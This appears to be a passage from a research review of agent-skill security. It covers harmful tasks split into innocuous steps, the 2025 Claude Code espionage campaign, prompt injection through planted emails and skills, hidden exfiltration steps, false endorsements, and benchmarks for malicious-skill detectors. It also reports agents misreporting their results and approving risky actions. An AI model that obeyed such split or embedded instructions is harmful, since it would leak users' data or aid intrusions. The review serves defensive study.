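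ToolShield caused no refusals on 170 ordinary tasks, and Claude's success rate on them barely changed, from 95.3% to 94.1%. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a later test in which ToolShield reduced average attack success across six models from 84% to 55%. That is close to the original improvement, but more than half the attacks still worked. The paper's own defence, DART, intervenes when the agent's internal states suggest that a run is drifting towards harm. It reduced the rate to 25%, with a somewhat lower usefulness score (85% against 91%).

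ToolShield's preparation might work well for taught procedures, because installing a skill, like connecting a tool, is a natural time to check what new things the agent can do. However, the experiments covered tools, not skills, and the instructor who supplies a skill may describe it misleadingly on purpose.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Attackers have also split tasks outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its software divided the intrusions into small technical tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that each looked legitimate on their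 own. The attackers also claimed to work for genuine security firms and to be running defensive tests.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Mistakes were also an obstacle in DecompBench, where they stopped more split tasks than refusals did.

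The case shows that the approach can succeed against a commercial agent. However, the account comes from the company itself and gives no failure rate for the individual requests. It is also unclear how much splitting the task contributed, because the attackers combined it with a cover story.

The sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. A harmful office procedure might run once a month among hundreds of legitimate tasks, so monitoring that depends on volume would be much less useful against it.

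### When all the steps are in one document

Two constraints on a malicious instructor help the defender. The instructor has to supply the steps together, and can't do as STING does and adapt each one to the agent's last reply unless they stay in contact with the agent.

It is hard to say how well DecompBench's results apply to taught procedures, because neither form of its tasks matches one. The whole form states the harmful goal without listing the steps, and the split form gives the steps one at a time. A malicious skill would contain all the steps but omit the goal or give a false one. An obvious experiment would be to put every subtask in one file and count the refusals, but DecompBench does not include this.

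*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 text models on 100 harmful requests split into fragments. Each model received all the fragments of a request at once, followed by a neutral question. When the text stated the harmful request outright, no model fulfilled it. When the models had to infer the request, they avoided fulfilling it only 55% of the time on average. That figure fell to 42% when the researchers scattered the fragments through a text of 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

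One of the models, GPT-oss-20b, could almost always reconstruct a harmless goal from similar fragments, so difficulty in piecing the fragments together doesn't seem to explain the models' failures. More reasoning helped the larger GPT-oss-120b, whose rate of safe responses rose from 72% at low effort to 92% at high effort on short texts, and from 12% to 63% on the longest. Extra safety training also helped a small model, but two trained versions refused 41% and 36% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% before training.

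Separate checkers can also miss most of these tasks. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 agent tasks in which plausible steps lead to harm, and gave the written steps to guard models. The guards flagged fewer than 5% of the tasks when they saw only the first step. When they saw all the steps, the best guard flagged 27.0%. These guards were small, general-purpose classifiers, so a stronger model instructed to examine procedures might do much better.

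Feng and colleagues also found that the software around a model affects what it will do. The attack success rate for Kimi-K2 was 24.6% in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. However, a newer version of Kimi was less safe in Claude Code than in OpenClaw. A test in one product is therefore weak evidence about another, which matters because people can move skills between products.

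Some agent systems use one model to divide a task and another to perform the subtasks, so the model that carries out a procedure may see only parts of it, even if the procedure arrived whole. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* tested tasks in which the user's instructions are harmless but the outcome can be harmful. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an attack success rate of 73.0% when it worked alone and 92.7% when GPT-5 divided the work and passed it subtasks, although the second arrangement also allowed more actions per task. Even when the researchers joined the subtasks back together, Claude could not recover the user's original intent. A checker should therefore read the procedure before the system divides it.

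A reviewer also has the advantage of only having to judge a task, while most of the models in these experiments were trying to complete one. In Fu and colleagues' study, GPT-oss-20b failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of its responses to fragmented requests when run at low reasoning effort, and in 13.0% at high effort. A model that only has to work out what a procedure achieves might therefore catch much of the harm that an agent misses while carrying out the procedure.

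## How often do separately harmless skills become harmful together?

A user who installs several skills can end up with a harmful procedure that no instructor wrote, because the agent may feed the output of one skill into another. Wang and colleagues estimated how many pairs of real skills carry this risk. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) observed what agents did with skills in a simulated setting. The two studies suggest that a small but significant share of pairs could cause harm, and that whether an agent causes it depends heavily on the model and the request.

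### Counting risky pairs on ClawHub

Wang and colleagues built a scanner, SkillReact, to check real skills against their rule about forbidden combinations of capabilities. They tried to download all 5,128 ClawHub entries their crawler listed and obtained 1,520 skills. When they retried 286 of the failed downloads, 269 succeeded, so those failures mostly came from faults in the crawler.

SkillReact looks for eight capabilities, and its search is deliberately broad. A sentence about calling an online service counts as network access even if the skill contains no code that does so. By this standard, 869 skills already had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, and any two of them could be installed together:

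651 × 650 / 2 = 211,575 pairs

SkillReact flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%. In 72% of the flagged pairs, the forbidden combination included reading files and sending data. The flagged share depends mostly on how SkillReact detects network access. It fell to under 2% when the researchers removed the network-access detector.

Wang and colleagues sampled 200 matches, 20 for each of the ten forbidden combinations, to find out how many flags deserved concern. A match is one pair of skills together with one forbidden combination it fits, so a pair that fits three combinations produces three matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each judged every match, and then a person gave the final verdict. A match counted as real if both skills actually had the capabilities and the harm was plausible.

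The reviewer judged 39 of the 200 matches to be real. After weighting for how common each combination is, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all matches are real, with a 95% interval of 11.3–27.4%.

This estimate rests on very few cases. The combination of reading files and sending data accounts for 43% of all matches, and the reviewer accepted only two of the 20 sampled from it. Accepting one more would have raised the overall estimate to about 20%. The reviewer also saw the two models' verdicts before deciding, and upheld all 159 on which the models agreed. The models may have been right each time, but their agreement may also have swayed the reviewer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a second reviewer and a pass with the models' verdicts hidden.

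### From 18% of matches to 4% of pairs

The 18.2% figure describes matches that SkillReact had already flagged. To estimate the share of all pairs that are risky, Wang and colleagues multiply it by the share of pairs that were flagged:

0.2225 × 0.182 ≈ 0.04

That is about 8,600 of the 211,575 pairs. The figure is low because SkillReact flagged fewer than a quarter of the pairs and most of its matches were false alarms.

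The multiplication assumes that if a pair has several matches, they are either all real or all false. SkillReact found 78,878 matches in the 47,075 flagged pairs, of which about 14,400 (18.2%) would be real. If each real match were in a different pair, 6.8% of all pairs would be risky, but the share could be below 4% if the real matches cluster in a few pairs. Some clustering is likely because the combinations overlap. For example, any pair that can access passwords, read files and send data matches three of the ten combinations.

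Even a 4% rate would matter to someone with many skills, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so ten skills drawn at random from the 651 would contain almost two risky pairs on average. People don't choose skills at random, though, and nobody has measured the rate for the sets they install.

### Does the combination make the agent do harm?

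A risky pair of skills can cause harm only if an agent uses it. To test whether models would, Wang and colleagues gave them the text of two skills whose combined capabilities would allow them to download a program and run it, then directly asked them to do so. They tested three such pairs, three times each per model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands to download and run the program in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The researchers also tested six models from other developers, but gave them no tools and recorded only whether their written answers complied. Three of these models complied fully in all nine trials, and Qwen3.7-max did so in one.

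The researchers then kept the request the same for those six models and changed only the installed skills:

| Installed skills | Complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The risky pair of skills did not make these models more willing to do harm. They complied no more often with that pair installed than with an unrelated pair, and they complied most often with no skills installed. The request was explicitly for the harmful action, and the outcome depended mainly on how each model responds to such requests. Haiku's nine out of nine is therefore poor evidence that the combination caused the harm.

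However, the control can't show whether a combination makes harm possible. The six models had no tools, so adding a skill could not give them new abilities to act. In the tests with Claude models, the agent already had a command line and could have downloaded and run a program without either skill. The control also left out Haiku, the most compliant of the Claude models, and Wang and colleagues do not assume that the result applies to it.

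An openly harmful request is also a poor proxy for a taught procedure, which would probably disguise its purpose. In a smaller test, the researchers hid the harmful instruction, and none of the 27 trials led to a forbidden action.

### A formula for the risk of a path

The claim that a combination causes harm can mean that it gives the agent the means, or that it makes the agent more likely to act. Xie and colleagues offer a formula that helps to separate the steps involved. They define a path as a sequence of skills in which the output of one affects the use of the next. The risk of a path in a given context is:

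r = a × q

Here a is the probability that the agent follows the path, and q is the probability that doing so ends in harm. Suppose an agent passes a file from an expense reader to an upload tool in 40 of 100 runs, and 10 of those 40 runs send a confidential file outside the company. Then a = 0.4, q = 0.25 and r = aq = 0.1. If the employer blocked uploads to outside addresses, q would fall to zero even if the agent combined the skills just as often.

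SkillReact looks for pairs of skills whose risk could be above zero, but it does not estimate a or q. The size of the risk matters more when an agent has many skills, and so many possible paths. Xie and colleagues approximate the chance that at least one of N paths causes harm as 1 − (1 − r)^N, where r is the average risk per path. With 100 paths and a 1% risk each, the chance is about 63%. They present this as a rough accounting method because real failures are not independent.

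Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, measures r directly, as the share of trials that end in harm. The agents work in a sandbox with mock files, services and approval systems. A trial counts as harmful only if the harmful event happens in the sandbox, not if the agent merely describes a risky action. The benchmark covers three ways one skill can affect another.

### Capability flow

In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. Xie and colleagues built 150 pairs, each with a read-only search skill and a second skill that could, for instance, change access permissions, alter network settings or schedule a task. A trial succeeded only if the second skill acted on the target the first had found.

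Across nine models, harm never occurred with the search skill alone and occurred in 1.4% of trials with the acting skill alone. With both skills, it occurred in 33.6% of trials, even though the neutrally worded task did not tell the agent to form a harmful chain. Telling the agent to use both skills raised the rate only slightly, to 35.9%.

This is stronger evidence that combinations matter than SkillReact's control, because the skills provided the means to cause harm and the task contained no harmful request. However, the scoring rule makes the contrast with single skills less impressive. It requires one skill to find the target and the other to act on it, so a trial with one skill could hardly succeed.

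Harm rates varied widely between models. With the neutral task, DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. A low rate could mean that a model never connected the two skills, or that it connected them and stopped. The second explanation seems more likely for Opus 4.5, because it caused harm in only 0.7% of trials even when told to use both skills.

### Trust transfer

In trust transfer, one skill endorses something and the agent then trusts what was endorsed too much. The researchers put agents in a simulated skill market and gave them the chance to install a harmful skill. Each of five models faced 401 trials in which a skill that appeared to do security reviews had first endorsed the installation, and 401 trials without the endorsement.

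Without an endorsement, the models installed the harmful skill in 1.1% of trials on average, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro ever did so. With an endorsement, the average rose to 83.9%. Four of the five models installed it in at least 96.5% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 25.2%.

A rule about combined capabilities could easily miss this problem, because the review skill only has to produce reassuring text and needs no access to files or networks. A taught procedure could include a similar step. For example, the spreadsheet skill described earlier presents an upload as validation.

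But the endorsed skill was harmful on its own, and the models nearly always rejected it without an endorsement. The experiment therefore tests whether a false endorsement can get a harmful skill accepted. It provides less evidence about combining two skills that are each harmless alone.

### Authorisation confusion

An agent may also mistake advice for permission. Xie and colleagues gave ten models 118 decisions about risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and human resources, and varied what the models read first:

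- With unrelated material, the models approved 15.7% of the risky requests.
- With an ordinary description of a related task, they approved 27.0%.
- With advice from another skill that resembled an approval but did not grant one, they approved 34.0%.

Only the last condition involves one skill influencing another. Most of the increase, 11.3 of 18.3 percentage points, appeared with the task description alone. Xie and colleagues highlight a 71.8% relative increase in risky approvals, but that figure compares the first two conditions, so it isn't evidence about combining skills.

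On a subset of 52 cases, the researchers also tested a skill that gave only plain findings or mild assessments. Models approved 18.4% of the risky requests after seeing its output, compared with 14.6% after unrelated material and 35.1% after the task description. Factual output from another skill therefore had little effect. Advice that sounded like approval had a larger effect, but the resulting approval rate of 39.6% was only 4.5 points higher than after the task description. Of the three mechanisms, this one has the weakest evidence that combining skills is what matters.

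### One test does not predict another

Five models took part in all three tests. The table gives the share of trials in which each caused harm when it had both skills and a neutral task, an endorsement, or advice that resembled approval:

| Model | Capability flow | Trust transfer | Authorisation confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 13.1% |
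| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.0% | 97.8% | 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 47.3% |

With the neutral task, Claude Opus 4.5 never caused harm through capability flow, but it accepted every false endorsement. A developer who tested only for capability flow would have thought the model was safe.

Developers have since released newer models than those in either study, and it is hard to predict how they would do. Opus 4.6 resisted false endorsements far better than Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.5 caused harm through capability flow in 48.1% of trials, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-5.4. The ranking of models will probably change with each release, whereas SkillReact's count of risky pairs would change only if the skills did.

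### Attacks that combine real skills

SkillReact covers real skills but includes few tests of behaviour, while SCR-Bench measures behaviour in settings without the permissions and clutter of a real workplace. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closer to combining real skills with tests of behaviour in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*. They examined 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean, and ran attacks on the risky combinations in working agents.

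Their tool, KnotScryer, is stricter than SkillReact. It connects two skills only if the agent can see the first skill's output, the second skill can use that type of data, and the agent can control the second skill's input. A language model then checks whether a plausible task would use the whole chain. KnotScryer found 612 harmful chains. To test each one, the researchers planted content, such as an email or web page, where the first skill would read it. They tried each chain up to twice with each combination of three agent products and three models. On average, 79.2% of the chains worked.

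The 612 chains found among the 13,598 skills, which form more than 92 million pairs, seem to understate how often skills become harmful together. On a set of 1,062 popular skills, KnotScryer found 13 chains, while a simpler method that matches risk labels, much as SkillReact matches capabilities, produced 829,462 matches. The researchers tested a random 500 of these matches with one model, GLM-5.1. The attack worked for 40.8% of them in an agent called Hermes, 7.0% in OpenClaw and 1.6% in OpenCode. Even at the lowest of these rates, about 13,000 of the matches would work. KnotScryer seems to find chains that work reliably but miss many others, and Li and colleagues don't claim to have found them all.

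Some of the skills counted as "clean" were also questionable on their own. A separate scanner from Cisco rated at least one skill unsafe in 522 of the 612 chains and every skill safe in only 84, so a stricter review of individual skills would have given some warning.

Li and colleagues also report a case that bears on whether the combination causes the harm. An agent had one skill for reading email and another for sending it. A planted email led the agent to send confidential contract figures to the attacker. When the researchers removed the sending skill and repeated the attack, the agent refused to send the data. This result is consistent with SkillReact's control, because installing a skill may give a model a way to carry out a harmful request without making it more willing to obey one. However, the case involved only one model and one pair of skills, and the planted email named the sending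 skill.

A search of more popular skills found far fewer problems. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) scanned 1,587 skills from 75 of the most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. Three analysts reviewed the results, and the researchers confirmed two harmful combinations, each with a working attack. GPT-5.2-Codex carried out the harmful action in two of 12 runs for one combination and five of 12 for the other. GLM-5 did so in seven and six runs, respectively.

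Two combinations among more than 1.2 million possible pairs is a far lower rate than SkillReact's 4%. The skills came from different sources, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Wang and colleagues counted a pair if the harm was plausible, while Gandhi and colleagues required evidence that one skill's output could lead another to do something the user had not authorised. Their scanner may also have missed risky combinations among the real skills, and nobody knows how many. It caught 99.6% of those in a test adapted from SCR-Bench, which they describe as the only public benchmark with labelled multi-skill cases.

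The attackers in both studies could not change any skill, so they had to plant content and hope the agent would read and obey it. A malicious instructor has more control because they write the text that the agent treats as its instructions. Gandhi and colleagues describe other researchers' attack, ColluSkill, which spreads a harmful payload across several skills written to depend on one another. Rates measured on unmodified skills may therefore underestimate what an instructor could achieve on purpose.

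## What harmful procedures have been found in publicly shared skills?

Researchers have found hundreds of malicious skills on public hubs. Most of the ones they describe contain a step that is harmful by itself, such as installing malware. Harmful procedures made up only of ordinary steps are rare among the known cases, but nobody has counted them, and the searches so far could easily have missed them.

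### A search through 98,380 skills

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, published in February 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for malicious skills on two hubs, SkillsMP and skills.rest. Both hubs mainly list skills that people have posted on GitHub, and neither vets them. The researchers collected 98,380 skills in January and narrowed them down in three stages:

- They scanned the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading passwords or sending data to an outside address. A language model helped to judge the instructions. This left 4,287 skills.
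- They ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious, such as a fake key leaving the container.
- Two researchers examined the logs and code of those 762 skills and judged 157 to be malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the others were honest tools that handle sensitive things, such as password managers and security-testing programs.

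Liu and colleagues regard their count of 157 dangerous skills as a minimum. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waits for a certain date or kind of computer would have done nothing. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills that matched a pattern but were not confirmed, and concluded that 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off. If that share held for all 4,130, there would be about 3,850 more dangerous skills. But nobody saw these skills do any harm, and a later recheck suggests that the researchers' labels were too harsh even for the skills they had confirmed.

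### What the 157 skills did

Liu and colleagues found two main types of harmful skills. In 110 skills, the agent would download and run outside code, usually to steal passwords and access keys. The researchers call the publishers of these skills data thieves. Another 16 skills, a type they call agent hijackers, contained instructions meant to override the agent's existing rules. One of these, an email skill, made the agent send the attacker a blind copy of every message without telling the user. Eight skills used both methods and 23 used neither.

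One publisher made 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, each impersonating a different brand. The overall statistics therefore partly reflect that attacker's habits.

The study found 632 problems in the 157 skills. Of these, 84.2% were in SKILL.md, the file of written instructions, and only 8.5% were in scripts, so a scanner that reads only scripts would miss most of them. SKILL.md can also contain commands for the agent to run, so the 84.2% figure doesn't show that attackers usually disguised the harm as innocent prose. The study counted 159 instances of downloading and running outside code, but only 100 problems of any kind were outside SKILL.md, so at least 59 of those instances must have been in that file. The publisher of the 85 template skills also accounted for 58.5% of all the problems.

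In 115 of the skills (73.2%), the researchers found functions that a reader could not have inferred from the public description. Almost half of these functions connected to undisclosed outside addresses. Others stayed inactive until some condition was met. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparing a skill's behavior with its documentation is the most productive way to find malicious skills. That comparison works less well when the author discloses the harmful step, as in the spreadsheet skill described earlier, whose instructions mention the upload.

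Liu and colleagues say the malicious skills went undetected for three months. Anthropic introduced the skill format only in October 2025, so none could have been available for much longer than that, and many were probably available for less time. The hubs removed or delisted all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

### The November recheck

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and, as mentioned earlier, confirmed that 95 were malicious. The table shows how they combined intent and harm to label each skill:

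| Author's intent | Could do damage | No damage identified |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Unclear | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

A skill with instructions to steal passwords is malicious even if the theft would fail, while one with unexplained hidden instructions is suspicious. Yang and colleagues judged 34 of the 157 skills benign, and another 28 were suspicious or risky.

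The recheck weakens two arguments for the original labels. Liu and colleagues cited the hubs' removal of all 157 skills as independent confirmation, but those included the 34 that Yang and colleagues consider benign. Liu and colleagues also reported that 99.6% of the skills their method flagged in a test were malicious. The malicious half of that test came from their own 157 skills, so the test could not reveal mistakes in those labels.

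The number of separate attackers may be small. Yang and colleagues confirmed 95 skills, and some of these must be among the 85 template skills because there were only 72 others. If they judged the template skills alike, they confirmed all 85 and only ten of the other 72.

A second collection of skills from public hubs had a higher share of confirmed malicious skills. After removing duplicates, Yang and colleagues confirmed that 148 of the remaining 193 skills (77%) were malicious.

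### ClawHavoc

The best-known campaign targeted ClawHub, which supplies skills for OpenClaw. Koi Security discovered the campaign on 1 February 2026, according to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*. Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the hub and found 341 malicious ones. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 335 of these appeared to come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The other six used different techniques, according to Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026).

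The malicious ClawHub skills looked like useful tools but required the user or agent to first install a supposed prerequisite, which was malware. SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills* lists keyloggers, backdoors and Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. The installation step alone did the harm, though a reader might have thought it was routine because many legitimate skills need extra software.

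Koi's findings imply that 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. Other audits found much lower rates:

- Snyk, a security company, confirmed malicious payloads in 76 of 3,984 skills (1.9%).
- *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, identified 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious (also 1.9%).
- Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 that they collected from ClawHub in April (0.9%).

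The audits used different methods and took place at different times, and a few busy publishers can greatly change the rate. Two publishers accounted for 552 of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed. By mid-July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable on ClawHub, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

The number of malicious skills has grown. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. During the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious from about 10,000 to over 25,000. Some of this increase may reflect growth in the total number of skills.

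### Later cases

ClawHub began screening skills after the February discoveries, but some malicious ones still got through. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five that were still available between February and May. Two were disguised as assistants for TradingView, a website for traders, and used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to install different malware. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one of them. Another skill delivered Atomic macOS Stealer. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

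The other two skills were meant to make money without installing malware. One, money-radar, was presented as a tool for comparing banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. It had the agent fetch a list of products from the publisher's website and always recommend them through referral links that benefited the publisher. The publisher could later change the agent's recommendations by editing this list, without changing the skill itself.

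The other, letssendit, had many people's agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet to buy a new token. The operator would buy first, at the lowest price, and could later sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for genuine demand. The harm depends on many agents following the same procedure, so someone who examined a single run would see only a small part of it.

SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack* describes another cryptocurrency scam, whose operators distributed it through ClawHub and promoted it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Straiker, the company that investigated the scam, also describes skills that added referral codes to earn hidden commissions or redirected users' funds to attackers. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, found a skill with instructions designed to make agents spread the skill, and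 compared the scheme to multi-level marketing.

### The presentation skill with a backup step

Zhao and colleagues describe a skill that comes much closer to a harmful procedure made of ordinary steps. It helps users create and edit PowerPoint presentations. After the agent edits a presentation and packs it into a file, the instructions require it to run a backup script, which sends the file to an outside server.

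Neither the instructions nor the script reveals the attack on its own. In the instructions, the backup looks like a sensible last step. The script uploads whatever file it receives, as legitimate backup and file-sharing tools do. A reviewer has to read both to see that the user's presentation will go to a stranger, and must also check whether the user agreed to that. When Zhao and colleagues tested existing scanners on this skill, two that rely on fixed rules classified it as benign.

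Zhao and colleagues say they found the backup step while analysing real-world skills, but their reference leads to a repository that other researchers created for a demonstration. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko added the step to a presentation skill that Anthropic had published and described the attack in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (October 2025). In their test, the user had told Claude Code not to ask again before running similar commands, so it uploaded the presentation without further approval. It then reported that it had made a backup. The web version of Claude restricted network traffic, which blocked the upload, but a modified attack still produced a link that would leak a password if the user opened it.

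Liu and colleagues found a nearly identical skill on SkillsMP and included it among their 157. It differed from the legitimate version by three added lines in a file of almost 500, and its title contained the words "Full Upload Injected". An attacker would be unlikely to choose that title, and SkillsMP automatically lists skills from GitHub, so this was probably a copy of the demonstration. It is the clearest example of an attack that needs both the instructions and the script, but it is poor evidence that criminals use the method, only that the method is possible.

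### How many contain a step that is bad by itself?

None of these studies sorted its cases by whether the harm needed several steps, but their descriptions allow a rough count. Here, a step counts as bad by itself if it would do harm or take control of the agent regardless of the other steps. Examples include installing malware and overriding the agent's safety rules.

| Cases | With a step that is bad by itself | Possibly only ordinary steps |
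|---|---|---|
| 335 ClawHavoc skills | All, judging by the published descriptions | None reported |
| 157 skills from the search of 98,380 | About 134 | Fewer than 23 |
| Five skills still on ClawHub in spring 2026 | 3 | 2, both borderline |

The 134 are the skills that ran outside code, overrode the agent's instructions or did both. The figure is approximate because honest installers also download and run code, and some of these skills may be among those that Yang and colleagues relabelled. Some of the remaining 23 were clearly bad for other reasons. One sent everything the user gave the agent through the attacker's server. The probable copy of the presentation demonstration is also among the 23.

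The borderline cases are money-radar and letssendit. Fetching a list of products and giving someone a link are ordinary actions, but an instruction to always use the publisher's referral links should raise suspicion. Paying into a stranger's wallet should also raise suspicion, although people do this when they buy cryptocurrency. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a report on scans of ClawHub, treats access to bank accounts and payment systems as a reason for extra scrutiny, but not as malicious in itself.

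Some attackers combine actions that could be innocent separately. In 58 of the 157 skills, Liu and colleagues found code or instructions both for collecting passwords or keys and for sending data out. They treat the combination as a sign of intent. But 82% of the skills with data-collection patterns also used techniques such as running outside code, so most of these attackers didn't rely on the combination to stay hidden.

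### Attackers' habits or gaps in detection?

Attackers have had little reason to build harmful procedures from ordinary steps, because a fake prerequisite takes far less planning and gives them control of the computer. An installed skill typically runs with all of the user's permissions, and many hubs did little or no vetting. Even after ClawHub introduced screening, the ClawHavoc method still worked for some skills. Attackers might put more effort into subtler procedures if hubs became better at blocking the obvious ones.

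However, the searches were poorly suited to finding subtler procedures. Liu and colleagues ran only the skills that matched one of their patterns and presumed the other 94,093 were benign. A harmful skill with only ordinary steps might not match any of the patterns. Even if it were run, it might not access the fake passwords, and the container had no payroll or customer list whose upload would have looked wrong. Reviewers would also struggle to establish the author's intent, so they might well label such a skill suspicious or risky. Yang and colleagues excluded those two categories when they tested detectors, because the detectors don't explicitly distinguish them.

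One small check did cover skills that matched no pattern. To test their method, Liu and colleagues drew a random sample of these and had two researchers examine each one. They kept 150 that both considered benign and replaced 12 on which they disagreed. This suggests that harmful skills are not common in the unmatched group, but it can't show that they are very rare. If 1% of the group were harmful, a random sample of 150 would still have a 22% chance of containing none:

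0.99^150 ≈ 0.22

One per cent of the group would be about 940 skills, six times the number the researchers originally labelled malicious. The 12 discarded skills add to the uncertainty, because two reviewers might easily disagree about a harmful procedure made of ordinary steps.

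## What can a reviewer detect before a taught procedure is used?

In published tests, the best automatic reviewers catch more than 90% of malicious skills, but they also flag so many harmless ones that most of their alarms on a real hub would be false. They detect suspicious steps better than they assess whether those steps are justified, which is a serious weakness when a harmful procedure consists of ordinary steps.

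The spreadsheet skill described earlier reads a CSV file, summarises it, and uploads it to an outside address for "validation". Different checks reveal different things about the skill.

### Fixed rules and language models

The simplest scanners apply fixed rules, such as a search for commands that download and run a program. Rules are fast, and three of the four rule-only scanners that Yang and colleagues timed took four seconds or less per skill. But the harmful step in the spreadsheet skill is an English sentence, and a rule that expects a command will not match it. Using rules alone, two scanners caught only 7.5% and 11.8% of the malicious skills in a dataset whose attacks are written in plain language. After the researchers added a language model, Qwen3.6, they caught 96.8% and 64.5%.

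A rule that instead flagged every upload would also flag some harmless skills. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, a rule-based scanner detected that a skill uploaded customer data, but rated this a medium risk and let the skill through. The same type of warning appeared for 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones, so a stricter rating would have blocked many harmless skills.

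*MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills and found that they differ widely in the trade-off between catching malicious skills and avoiding false alarms. VirusTotal wrongly flagged only four harmless skills but caught 21.6% of the malicious ones. Sentry, the strongest scanner overall, caught 98.4% but wrongly flagged 937 harmless skills, or 23%.

A language model can recognize the upload instruction however the author words it. It can also check whether a summary requires uploading the whole file.

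### Comparing the stated purpose with the steps

Some reviewers make that question the centre of the check. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a scanner that works through five questions:

- What does the skill claim to do?
- Do its scripts, settings and dependencies match that claim?
- Does it contain hidden instructions or unauthorised behaviour?
- What is the worst that could happen if someone installed it?
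- Is the skill as a whole normal, suspicious or malicious?

The spreadsheet skill claims to produce a summary, but at worst it could leak the payroll. The upload does not help produce the summary, so a careful reviewer should at least call the skill suspicious. A legitimate skill that relies on an online validation service would look much the same in review, so the mismatch is a good reason to investigate but does not prove that the skill is harmful.

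Mismatches cause many false alarms. Yang and colleagues studied 345 mismatch findings that had contributed to harmless skills being blocked. In 43% of them, the mismatch was real but innocent, such as a description that exaggerated what the skill could do. Another 18% concerned skills that had no permission declaration, and the remaining 39% were wrong or poorly supported.

### Six detectors on seven datasets

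In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Two datasets contain skills from public hubs, and researchers constructed the other five. Hubs use four of the detectors, and the other two, skillscan-security and skill-vetter, are community tools. Yang and colleagues ran each detector that uses a language model with Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4.

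They ranked the detectors by F1, a score that combines precision P (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) with recall R (the share of malicious skills that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows each detector with the language model that gave it the highest F1, along with the results for rules alone.

| Detector | Method | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
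|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | Rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillspector | Rules | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| skillspector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

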